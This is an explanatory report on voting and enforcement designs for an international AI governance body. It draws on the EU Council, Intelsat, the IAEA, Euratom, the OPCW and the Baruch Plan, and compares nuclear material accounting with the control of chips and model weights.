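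Forethought estimates that about 45 per cent of the organisations founded after the Second World War used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting. The figures come from Blake and Payton's *Balancing design objectives* (2015), which covers 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Majority voting is also the most common rule in their analysis. Blake and Payton recorded the rule for ordinary decisions in each organisation's highest body when it was founded, so the figures leave out later changes and special rules for important matters. They counted supermajorities as majority voting. They also gave a small regional body the same weight as the UN, and half of the organisations had fewer than ten founders.

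Their statistical results are more useful for designing an AI body. If no major power took part and the subject was neither security nor economics, a body with five founders had about a 50 per cent chance of choosing unanimity. With more than 40 founders, such a body had a close to zero chance of choosing unanimity and was almost certain to choose majority voting. Dealing with security raised the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points, and being a bank or fund raised the chance of weighted voting by 76 percentage points.

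A global AI body would have many members and deal with security, so these results give conflicting predictions for it. Like a development bank, it would be useless without the few countries that have the most to contribute. Blake and Payton think such countries can demand extra votes because they could manage outside the organisation. But countries with few votes have less reason to carry out decisions they opposed. To enforce its decisions, a development bank can withhold loans from these countries, and an AI body could withhold chips.

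### Counting votes twice

The American founders faced a similar dispute in 1787. Large states wanted seats in Congress to follow population, and small states wanted to keep the equal votes they had under the Articles of Confederation. Under the compromise they reached, seats in the House of Representatives follow population, each state has two senators, and a bill must pass both chambers. The 26 least populous states can form a majority in the Senate with less than a fifth of the country's people, but they can't pass a law without the House.

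O'Neill and Peleg (2000) point out in *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations* that two chambers would make little sense in a body of governments, because each government would tell its delegates in both chambers to vote the same way. They suggest holding a single vote and counting it twice, first with all countries equal and then with countries weighted. A measure would need a majority in both counts to pass.

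O'Neill and Peleg took the idea from a dispute in seventeenth-century Moravia. Forty of the 45 members of a Jewish community backed one candidate for synagogue caretaker, but the other five paid 60 per cent of the community's dues. Rabbi Menahem Mendel Krochmal upheld a local rule that the winner needed a majority of both people and money, so the forty could not appoint their candidate alone.

The EU's Council of member governments uses a similar rule for most laws. A law proposed by the Commission needs the support of 55 per cent of the countries, now 15 of 27, and those countries must contain 65 per cent of the EU's people. At least four countries must oppose a law to block it on the population count, since otherwise Germany, France and Italy could stop any law alone. But each government still has a veto on tax and security. A limit on frontier AI would affect national security, so even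 governments used to the double majority might insist on unanimity.

O'Neill and Peleg calculated, partly from UN voting records, that requiring half of both counts would make measures only slightly harder to pass than a simple majority does. An AI body would probably deadlock more often than their estimate implies, because most UN resolutions aren't binding and governments risk little by supporting them.

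Another compromise gives every country some basic votes and shares out the rest by size. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did this when it was founded, but it fixed the number of basic votes while the other votes grew with members' contributions. Basic votes fell from 11 per cent of the total in 1946 to about 2 per cent by 2000, and are now about 5 per cent.

Extra votes don't always bring extra power. O'Neill and Peleg give the example of three members with one, three and three votes. If a measure needs four of the seven votes, any two members can pass it, so the smallest is as powerful as the others. If it needs five, it passes only when both large members support it, so the smallest member's vote never matters.

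### A ten-country example

Suppose ten countries create an AI body. Country A has almost half of their computing capacity, while country F has the most people.

| Country | Share of computing capacity (%) | Share of population (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 10 |
| B | 25 | 30 |
| C | 8 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 3 |
| F | 4 | 35 |
| G | 3 | 5 |
| H | 2 | 6 |
| I | 1 | 3 |
| J | 1 | 1 |

A measure needs more than half of the votes. Under the double majority, it needs support from at least six countries that together have more than half of the computing capacity.

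| Measure | Supporters | Equal votes | Votes by computing capacity | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the largest training runs | C to J (8 countries, 30%) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Exempt A and B from inspections | A and B (2 countries, 70%) | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Inspect A's data centres | B to G (6 countries, 51%) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Fund computing centres in F to J | A and F to J (6 countries, 56%) | Passes | Passes | Passes |

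If each country had one vote, eight countries could limit training that takes place mostly in the other two, A and B, which would probably leave. If votes were weighted by computing capacity, A and B could exempt themselves from the rules. The double majority prevents both outcomes.

It also lets either side block a measure. The five smallest countries have only 11 per cent of the capacity, but together they can block any measure because it needs six supporters. A and E can also block together, because they have exactly half of the capacity. A cannot block a measure alone, as the vote to inspect its data centres shows. If the body required 60 per cent of capacity instead of half, A could block everything, since the other nine countries have only 55 per cent.

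Middle-sized countries get less protection. A can outvote B, C, D and E with the support of the five smallest members, which it might win by offering them cheap computing. Such deals are legal and fairly routine, according to *International Vote Buying* (2013). A would also need to persuade five governments under equal votes, but under the double majority its own capacity supplies most of the second count.

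The result changes again if the body copies the EU and counts people instead of computers. The eight countries that want to limit training have 60 per cent of the population, less than the 65 per cent required. But the EU's rule requires at least four countries to block a proposal, and only A and B oppose this one, so the limit passes. Country A would have good reason to reject a charter with this rule.

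The double majority makes every measure harder to pass, so the default when members can't agree matters a lot. A deadlock favours A if companies may train models until the body votes to stop them, but it stops large training runs if each one needs the body's approval. The founders could also set different thresholds, for example requiring a double majority to relax a safety limit but only six countries to impose a 30-day pause.

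### How Intelsat made the United States need partners

The United States accepted limits on its own votes in Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The US government could have built the network alone in the early 1960s. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that it chose not to because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing an American system on other countries would have undermined that victory.

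The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out Intelsat's temporary rules of 1964, which gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs. The United States had 61 per cent, the United Kingdom 8.4, and France and Germany 6.1 each. New members could have at most 17 per cent between them, which kept the American share just above half.

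The United States could win an ordinary vote alone if enough partners attended. On fourteen important matters, including budgets and the type of satellite, it needed at least 12.5 more votes from its partners. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so it also needed some support from Europe. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain early contracts, budgets or launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 more votes, and the United States could go ahead with the support of those three countries alone. The committee took most decisions unanimously, but its members knew what would happen if they voted.

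Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited any one member of its board to 40 per cent of the votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four board members who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three members, however many votes they held. The United States could therefore block a decision under the two-thirds rule, but not one that nearly every other member supported.

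The Americans agreed to lose votes later because they expected their technological lead to shrink and cared most about the early choice of satellite. A country that expects its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to make the same bargain. But the United States depends on allies more for chipmaking than it did for satellites, so the allies could ask for more.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to a joint AGI project with nine founding countries. The United States would own 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the project's rules, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, but companies would have no vote.

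The United States could therefore decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so at least five of the other eight founders would have to agree with the United States.

The requirement for founders' agreement matters more than it appears to from the percentages. Suppose companies buy the whole 23 per cent and the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing carries no votes. The United States would then have 52 of the remaining 67 votes, or 78 per cent, and could reach two-thirds alone. The draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves out the requirement for founders' agreement, so the allies might have no say even in major decisions. The treaty could prevent this by requiring two-thirds of all equity, whether or not it carries a vote.

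Voting rules would also do little good if the United States could ignore the result. Forethought therefore suggests putting half of the project's computing outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and at least two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it.

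### Fusion, seabed mining and nuclear energy

ITER, a project to build an experimental fusion reactor, brings together the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU contributes 45.6 per cent and the others 9.1 per cent each, and votes are weighted by contribution, according to Forethought's review of voting rules. The weights matter less than they seem to, because ITER's founding agreement (2006) requires unanimity for the council's rules of procedure, and the text in Law Insider's *Common use of Council Clause in Contracts* requires it for the weights themselves. On less important matters, members try to reach consensus before they vote. Rivals can evidently accept unequal votes when each keeps a veto over the main questions, but ITER doesn't require any of them to stop a national project.

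The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the deep ocean floor, lets groups of countries with particular interests block decisions instead of giving large countries more votes. Its council has four chambers: four large consumers of the minerals, four large investors in seabed mining, four exporters and 24 developing countries. A substantive decision needs two-thirds of the whole council, and a majority in any chamber can block it, so three of the four investors can stop a decision that the other 33 members support.

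An AI body could have separate chambers for countries that make chips, develop frontier models, host data centres or mainly use AI. This would protect chipmaking countries, whose small populations would give them few votes if votes were based on population. But each extra chamber would give another small group the power to block a safety rule.

The United States has never joined the Seabed Authority. Forethought attributes this to the lack of weighted voting, but American domestic politics also mattered. The Authority's chambers come from a 1994 agreement that answered many American objections. President Clinton signed it, but the Senate never approved it. An AI charter could likewise satisfy American negotiators and still fail to win Senate approval.

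The IAEA favours countries with advanced nuclear technology by reserving 13 of the 35 seats on its board for them. All IAEA members elect the other 22, and each board member has one vote. If everyone votes, the 22 elected members can pass an ordinary decision without the other 13, but not the budget, which needs 24 votes. The 13 reserved seats aren't tied to named countries, so their holders can change as technology spreads. If the IAIO reserved seats in the same way, as Trager and colleagues suggest, its members would have to agree on what counts as advanced AI.

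The table compares how these and other bodies take important decisions.

| Body | How votes compare | What a decision needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Equal in the Senate, by population in the House | Majority in both chambers | Either chamber |
| EU Council | One count by country, one by population | 55% of countries with 65% of people | 13 countries, or four with more than 35% of people |
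| UN General Assembly | Equal | Two-thirds | More than a third of those voting |
| UN Security Council | Equal, but five members have vetoes | Nine of fifteen, with no veto | Any permanent member, even over nuclear sanctions |
| NATO | Equal | Unanimity | Any member |
| WTO | Equal | Consensus in practice | Any member |
| IMF | Mainly by size of economy | 85% to change the charter or voting shares | The United States alone |
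| Intelsat, 1964 | By share of costs | Largest member's votes plus 12.5 | The United States, or the Europeans together |
| Intelsat, from 1973 | By use, up to 40% | Two-thirds of votes from four board members, or all members but three | Four board members with more than a third of votes |
| ITER | By contribution | Unanimity on the main questions | Any member |
| Seabed Authority council | Equal, in four chambers | Two-thirds, with no chamber opposed | A majority in any chamber |
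| IAEA board | Equal | Two-thirds for the budget | 12 of 35 members |

### What would the weights measure?

Computing capacity is closest to what an AI body would regulate, but countries would disagree about how to count it. If an American company owns a data centre in Norway, the votes could go to either country. Counting by location would let a government gain votes by subsidising half-empty data centres, while counting by owner would give more votes to the United States. The body would also have to adjust for chip speed, or a warehouse of obsolete hardware would count as much as a modern data centre.

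Tying a country's votes to the chips it declares would give its government a reason to report them all, since a secret cluster would earn no votes. But this would also reward countries for buying more chips, which is awkward for a body that may want to slow an AI race.

Financial contributions are easier to check, but rich countries could buy control and use it to help their friends. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a working paper on international organisations, finds that large economies can steer resources towards preferred partners when contributions bring votes. In an AI body, those resources might include computing time or access to models.

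Intelsat based votes on each country's use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico increased the American share. AI use would be even easier to inflate, because software can generate millions of requests. It would also be hard to measure, because nobody can reliably count the use of a model people run on their own computers.

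Population is much harder to fake, and it measures how many people a decision could affect. But it is a poor guide to who can build a dangerous model. Country F in the example would have the most votes but only 4 per cent of the computing capacity.

A formula can combine several measures and narrow the gap in votes between large and small countries. The IMF's formula uses the size and openness of each economy, the variability of its international payments, and its reserves, then slightly reduces the differences between countries. Allocating votes by the square root of each country's computing capacity would reduce them more. In the ten-country example, this would cut A's share from 45 to 25 per cent.

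The weights would also need regular updates. Forethought thinks the United States has too many votes in the IMF and China too few, but changing the shares requires 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block it. AI could make weights out of date much faster. If country B doubled its computing capacity in a year while the other countries' capacity stayed the same, its share would rise from 25 to 40 per cent, and A's would fall from 45 to 36 per cent.

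Automatic updates would prevent A from blocking the change, and averaging capacity over three years would discourage countries from buying more just before a count. A cap like Intelsat's and a second vote count by country would limit what anyone could gain by manipulating the figures. A would still prefer to freeze the weights while it was ahead, and B would want to update them every year. Intelsat's founders handled a similar disagreement by accepting temporary rules that favoured the leader and setting a timetable for negotiating new ones.

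## How do federal-style designs compare with the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies?

The IAEA is the favourite model for a global AI body, but the first plan for international control of nuclear technology was much closer to a federation. In 1946 the United States proposed an authority that would own or run every dangerous nuclear plant and license the rest. No great power could have vetoed its own punishment for breaking the rules. The plan failed, and in 1957 governments settled for the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

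### The 1946 plan for an atomic authority

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by a group of American officials, executives and scientists including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, set out the original design in March 1946. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority with the exclusive right to carry out all intrinsically dangerous work. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the production plants and conduct all research on explosives. Countries and their citizens could do the rest, such as other research and running safer reactors, under licence. The group had first considered a treaty banning atomic weapons, with compliance checked by inspectors, but decided it would not provide adequate security.

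This division would have made cheating easier to spot. The Carnegie Endowment explains that if only the Authority may enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant is a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also have spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil.

Oppenheimer and his colleagues expected the line between dangerous and safe work to move as the science advanced, and they assigned the Authority to review it. Guerreschi's definition of "safe AGI" would work in much the same way, so in both designs the central body has a large say in how far its own powers extend.

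Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the UN, added the penalties. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (14 June 1946), Baruch called for swift and certain penalties, with no veto to protect violators. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

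Baruch also suggested that the UN could hold individuals responsible, as the Allies had just done at Nuremberg with Nazi leaders. National atomic agencies would have been subordinate to the Authority wherever its work required it. Both features are federal and consistent with Hamilton's reasoning. But Baruch had no answer to Hamilton's other point. If the Soviet Union or the United States had refused to hand over the accused or close an illegal plant, the only penalty left would have been war.

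### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The two sides could not agree on whether disarmament or the control system should come first. Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. By then the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to surveys and given up its chance to build a bomb of its own. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, beginning with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing stocks. His plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

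The veto was the other obstacle. Delegates who applauded Baruch in public called his veto clause "unrealistic" in private, according to TIME's *Faces to the Sun*. The veto was the Soviet Union's main protection in the UN, where it was heavily outnumbered. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union blocked it in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

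Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan. According to Soviet documents described in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from the same period that radical schemes for control can win broad support, though much of it may be shallow or cynical.

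A treaty to halt frontier AI would face the same problem of who acts first. If the leading country stopped training first, it would have to trust that its rivals had no hidden chips. If the rivals opened their data centres first, the leader could keep improving its models while it learned about theirs. Baruch proposed moving in stages fixed in the charter. An AI treaty could also set stages, in which both sides would register their chips, then admit inspectors, then stop the largest training runs. The stages would have to be short, because the leading country gains from every month of delay.

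After the UN commission dissolved in 1952, President Eisenhower offered a more modest bargain in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Countries would get help with peaceful nuclear technology and accept checks on how they used it. The IAEA opened on that basis in 1957, and governments kept their mines, plants and any nuclear weapons they had.

### How the IAEA checks a country

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the IAEA most of its present inspection work. The process has five steps.

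1. **Agreement.** Each country that has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspection only at civilian sites they choose to offer.
2. **National accounting.** The government sets up an office that records how much material each plant holds, and reports the figures and the plant designs to the IAEA.
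3. **Inspection.** IAEA inspectors compare the records with what they find. They count and weigh items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind.
4. **Finding.** If inspectors cannot confirm that the material is still in peaceful use, the director general tells the 35-country board, which can find the country in non-compliance by a simple majority.
5. **Referral.** The board reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

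IAEA inspectors compare the amount of nuclear material a plant should have with the amount they measure. Suppose a plant begins the month with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships out 100. It should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 517, they have to decide whether measurement error explains the three-kilogram gap. They compare the gap with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

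Accounting for nuclear material is harder at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the margin of error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore check the inventory more often at such plants and monitor the equipment as well as the material.

Until the 1990s inspectors concentrated on material that governments had declared, so a government could keep accurate records at a declared plant while running a second one in secret. The Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997, is meant to close this gap. A country that accepts it must also describe its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, and can swab surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium. More than 140 countries have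 brought the protocol into force, but the treaty does not oblige anyone to accept it.

### Euratom's power over companies

In most of Europe, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) adds a layer of inspection between the national government and the IAEA. Six countries founded Euratom in 1957, and its members are now the same as the EU's. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and deal directly with the companies that hold nuclear material. If a company refuses them entry, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice to order the inspection.

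The Commission can also punish companies directly. It can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, take away nuclear material, or place a company under outside management for up to four months. It used this last power in 1990 against a German fuel manufacturer that had sent enriched uranium to the United States without declaring it. Euratom also owns the plutonium and enriched uranium in its members' civilian industries, although the companies have the right to use it. This arrangement weakly resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, and it covers civilian material in France, a nuclear power.

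The IAEA checks Euratom's work under a joint agreement and carries out many inspections alongside it. An AI body could use regional inspectorates in the same way. Several small countries could share engineers, and the global body would review one competent office instead of ten weak ones. But Euratom can give orders to companies because it shares a court and a legal system with the EU, and few other regions have comparable institutions. A regional inspectorate might also be lenient with the region's main employer.

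### What inspectors caught and missed in Iraq and North Korea

An audit of declared material can miss undeclared work, as it did in Iraq. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared fuel in place, while Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors uncovered it in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had given them much wider access. The Additional Protocol was largely a response to this failure.

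The IAEA did better in its second test in Iraq. In early 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, and its own search later confirmed he was right. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, cite the episode as proof that a well-designed secretariat can stand up to its most powerful member. The episode also shows that such a member can ignore the secretariat's findings even when they are correct.

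North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. IAEA chemists analysed samples from the plant and found that there had been several operations, so the country probably had more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite images pointed to two hidden waste sites. When North Korea refused to let inspectors visit them, the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council in April 1993. The technical work was excellent, but it did not prevent North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the nuclear tests that followed. Inspectors also had no access to the enrichment plant that North Korea later built and revealed to American visitors in 2010.

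### The position in Iran in late 2026

Iran hid its early enrichment work for about 18 years, until an opposition group exposed a plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). A 2015 agreement relaxed the sanctions in return for strict limits and closer inspection. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then began to exceed the limits.

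On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time over uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined the attack. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA later that month, complaining that the agency had failed to condemn the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)).

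Inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites by November 2025, according to the IAEA (2025). But another war began on 28 February 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that it also hit nuclear facilities.

The IAEA's board finally sent its non-compliance finding on Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. Twenty-three members voted in favour, three voted against, eight abstained and one had lost its vote because it owed money, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). China and Russia opposed the referral and can veto new sanctions. Security Council resolutions that came back into force in 2025 already require Iran to suspend enrichment, but the IAEA cannot check whether it has.

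At the November board meeting, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). It has also lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That stock contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities, which matches Grossi's warning that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it. Some Iranian lawmakers have submitted a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (PressTV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026).

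Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), denies any breach in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*. He argues that the attacks made safe inspection impossible and that the IAEA withdrew its inspectors first. He also argues that the IAEA has never shown that Iran diverted any material. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States reply that inspectors are ready to return and that no technical or safety reason prevents them. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), adds that a country may never suspend its safeguards duties.

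Najafi's argument is stronger for the bombed sites than for the missing paperwork. Iran could report where the Isfahan plant is without sending anyone into it. But a government at war has an obvious reason to hide the location of a plant its enemies want to destroy. The draft treaty against superintelligence would create the same conflict. Countries would register their data centres, and other members could attack them as a last resort, so governments that expected an attack would register fewer.

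### How the chemical weapons agency works

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began work in 1997 and has 193 member states. Its founding treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, treats its members more equally than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, because no member may keep chemical weapons and every member with a relevant industry has to accept inspection.

Each government must create a national authority to deal with the OPCW and make it a crime for people under its jurisdiction to do what the convention forbids governments to do. The authority collects declarations from companies that make or use certain chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit a selection of the sites. They made 241 industrial inspections a year just before the pandemic. They also watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States destroyed the last of these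 in July 2023.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses trade to give countries a reason to join. Members may not trade the more dangerous listed chemicals with countries outside the convention, a modest form of the conditional market access that the IAIO would use. Even in the United States, the chemical industry warned before the Senate approved the convention in 1997 that staying out could cost it $600 million a year in exports.

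The OPCW also has a power that the designers of an AI body might want. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other government has no right to refuse. The 41-country executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, at least 31, vote to do so within twelve hours. The host may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter.

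No government requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 28 years. A request would amount to a public accusation and might expose the intelligence behind it, and the accused government could request an inspection in return. If inspectors found nothing, the accused would look innocent. The United States also weakened these inspections with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse any that may threaten national security. An AI charter could reduce these problems by requiring inspections of some randomly chosen undeclared sites, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

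Syria was the OPCW's hardest test. It joined in 2013, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors soon doubted that its declaration was complete. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect the Syrian government, so OPCW members acted through their own organization, where no country has a veto. In 2018 they voted to let the agency identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step made President Assad's government cooperate fully. Inspectors got access to undeclared sites only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

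### When a treaty meets a federal constitution

The duty to punish individuals caused an unexpected problem in the United States. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband was the father of her friend's baby. She spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law Congress had passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she faced six years in prison.

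Bond argued that the prosecution interfered with Pennsylvania's power to deal with ordinary local crime. The federal government relied partly on *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 case about migratory birds in which the Supreme Court let Congress carry out a treaty through a law it might otherwise have had no power to pass. If that rule has no limits, a president and two-thirds of the Senate could enlarge the federal government's powers by making a treaty.

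In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices sided with Bond, but for different reasons. Six avoided the constitutional question by holding that the law did not cover a local assault, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant the law to reach one. Justice Scalia thought the law plainly did cover the assault and was unconstitutional for that reason. The Court left the 1920 decision in place.

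The ruling did little harm to the convention, because Pennsylvania already had laws against assault. A similar ruling on an AI treaty could leave a gap if no state law banned the conduct. Congress could lower the risk by clearly banning unlicensed frontier training. Such a ban probably falls within its authority over interstate commerce, because developers get their chips, power and customers from many states. Congress would also need federal inspectors, since it can't order state officials to carry out inspections.

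Other federations have stricter limits. A 1937 ruling prevents Canada's parliament from using a treaty to make laws in areas that belong to the provinces. Canada could therefore sign a broad AI treaty but depend on ten provincial legislatures to carry out parts of it. A narrow treaty about chips and very large training runs would raise this problem less often than one that also covered schools, hospitals and hiring.

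### Who is bound, who inspects and who punishes?

| Body or proposal | Whom the rules bind | Who inspects | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's authority (1946) | Governments, and possibly individuals | The authority | UN members, with no veto |
| IAEA | Governments | IAEA, using national accounts | Security Council, subject to veto |
| Euratom | Governments and companies | European Commission | Commission, for breaches by companies |
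| OPCW | Governments, which must pass laws that bind people | OPCW | National courts for people; members and the Security Council for governments |
| IAIO | Countries that choose to take part | National regulators, whose work the IAIO reviews | National regulators for companies; trading partners for countries |
| Belfield's agency | Governments | National regulators, later also the agency | National regulators for companies; chip exporters for countries |
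| Christoph's organisation | Governments and companies | The organisation | The organisation for companies; trading partners and the Security Council for governments |
| Draft treaty against superintelligence | Governments | Technical body, United States and China | Member states |

Only Euratom has both direct power over companies and a long working record, but its members are neighbouring countries that share a court. The OPCW is a more realistic model for a worldwide body. Its members all turn the same prohibitions into national law, and international inspectors then visit the companies.

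The last column shows why Belfield and Trager and colleagues turn to trade for enforcement. The IAEA has caught several states cheating, but it must refer each serious case to the UN Security Council, where an ally of the suspect may hold a veto. Chip exporters could act without the Council, but they would have to agree among themselves, and some might also want to protect the suspect.

### Are chips like uranium?

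Nuclear inspection depends on a few physical facts, and chips share some of them.

| | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight and analysis | Yes, one by one | No, because copies are free |
| How hard is it to make? | Needs rare plants and equipment | Needs even rarer factories | Hard to train, trivial to copy |
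| Does it leave traces? | Yes, particles and radiation | Power use and heat, which are less specific | Almost none |
| Does it lose its usefulness? | Very slowly | Within several years | Slowly for dangerous uses |
| Can a supplier cut it off? | Yes, for new material | Yes, for new chips | No, after a copy has leaked |

Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear material. Many countries have uranium in the ground, but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Each chip can carry a serial number, whereas plutonium often passes through a plant as a liquid that inspectors can measure only approximately. Backovsky and Bryson answer the objection that software is too ephemeral to govern by pointing out that computation needs hardware, space and energy, and that American export controls on chips already resemble those on nuclear equipment.

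It is harder to check how people use a chip. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent has few innocent uses, so its presence alone is suspicious, but the same chip can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather. Inspectors would have to examine what the chips are computing as well as the chips themselves, which brings back the worries about commercial secrets.

A threshold for plutonium also stays valid longer than one for AI chips. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb now and will still be enough in fifty years. But as training methods improve, the same chips can produce a more capable model, so a chip count that seemed reassuring one year could be alarming a few years later.

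The comparison no longer holds once a developer has trained the model. Nuclear accounting works because stolen material leaves a shortfall, so a store that loses three kilograms of plutonium is three kilograms lighter. Copying a model leaves the original in place, and the owner's records still balance. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte. It would fit on a cheap portable drive, and a fast connection of ten gigabits a second could send it abroad in about 13 minutes.

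Inspectors can borrow methods from nuclear inspections for the chips and the training run, but they need other methods for the finished model, such as strict security at the data centre and limits on who may hold the weights. Someone who steals the weights still needs chips to run them, though far fewer than training required.

The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have no nuclear weapons and requires much less of the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI body that treated the leading AI countries the same way would apply the least scrutiny to those most able to build a dangerous system.

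### How much hope does the nuclear record justify?

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) make the hopeful case that the world has governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018. The OPCW offers some of the best evidence for their argument. Recipes for nerve agents are as easy to copy as software, yet nearly every country has given up chemical weapons, partly because making them still takes special ingredients and equipment that inspectors can look for.

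Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), posted three months earlier, takes a more sceptical view of the history. It concludes from the Baruch Plan that even the best negotiators, acting in good faith, may achieve nothing, especially with dictatorships. It suggests that a single powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial enforcement at particular points.

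Backovsky and Bryson list further objections from nuclear experts. Governments built the nuclear system mostly in response to crises, and waiting for a crisis could be too late for AI. American efforts may have done more to contain the technology than international cooperation did. The routes to disaster are less clear for AI than for nuclear weapons. Backovsky and Bryson accept most of this history but think the critics focus too much on technical differences. They think the main lesson comes from the IAEA's institutional design, which combines expert staff, political access and enough independence for governments to trust its findings.

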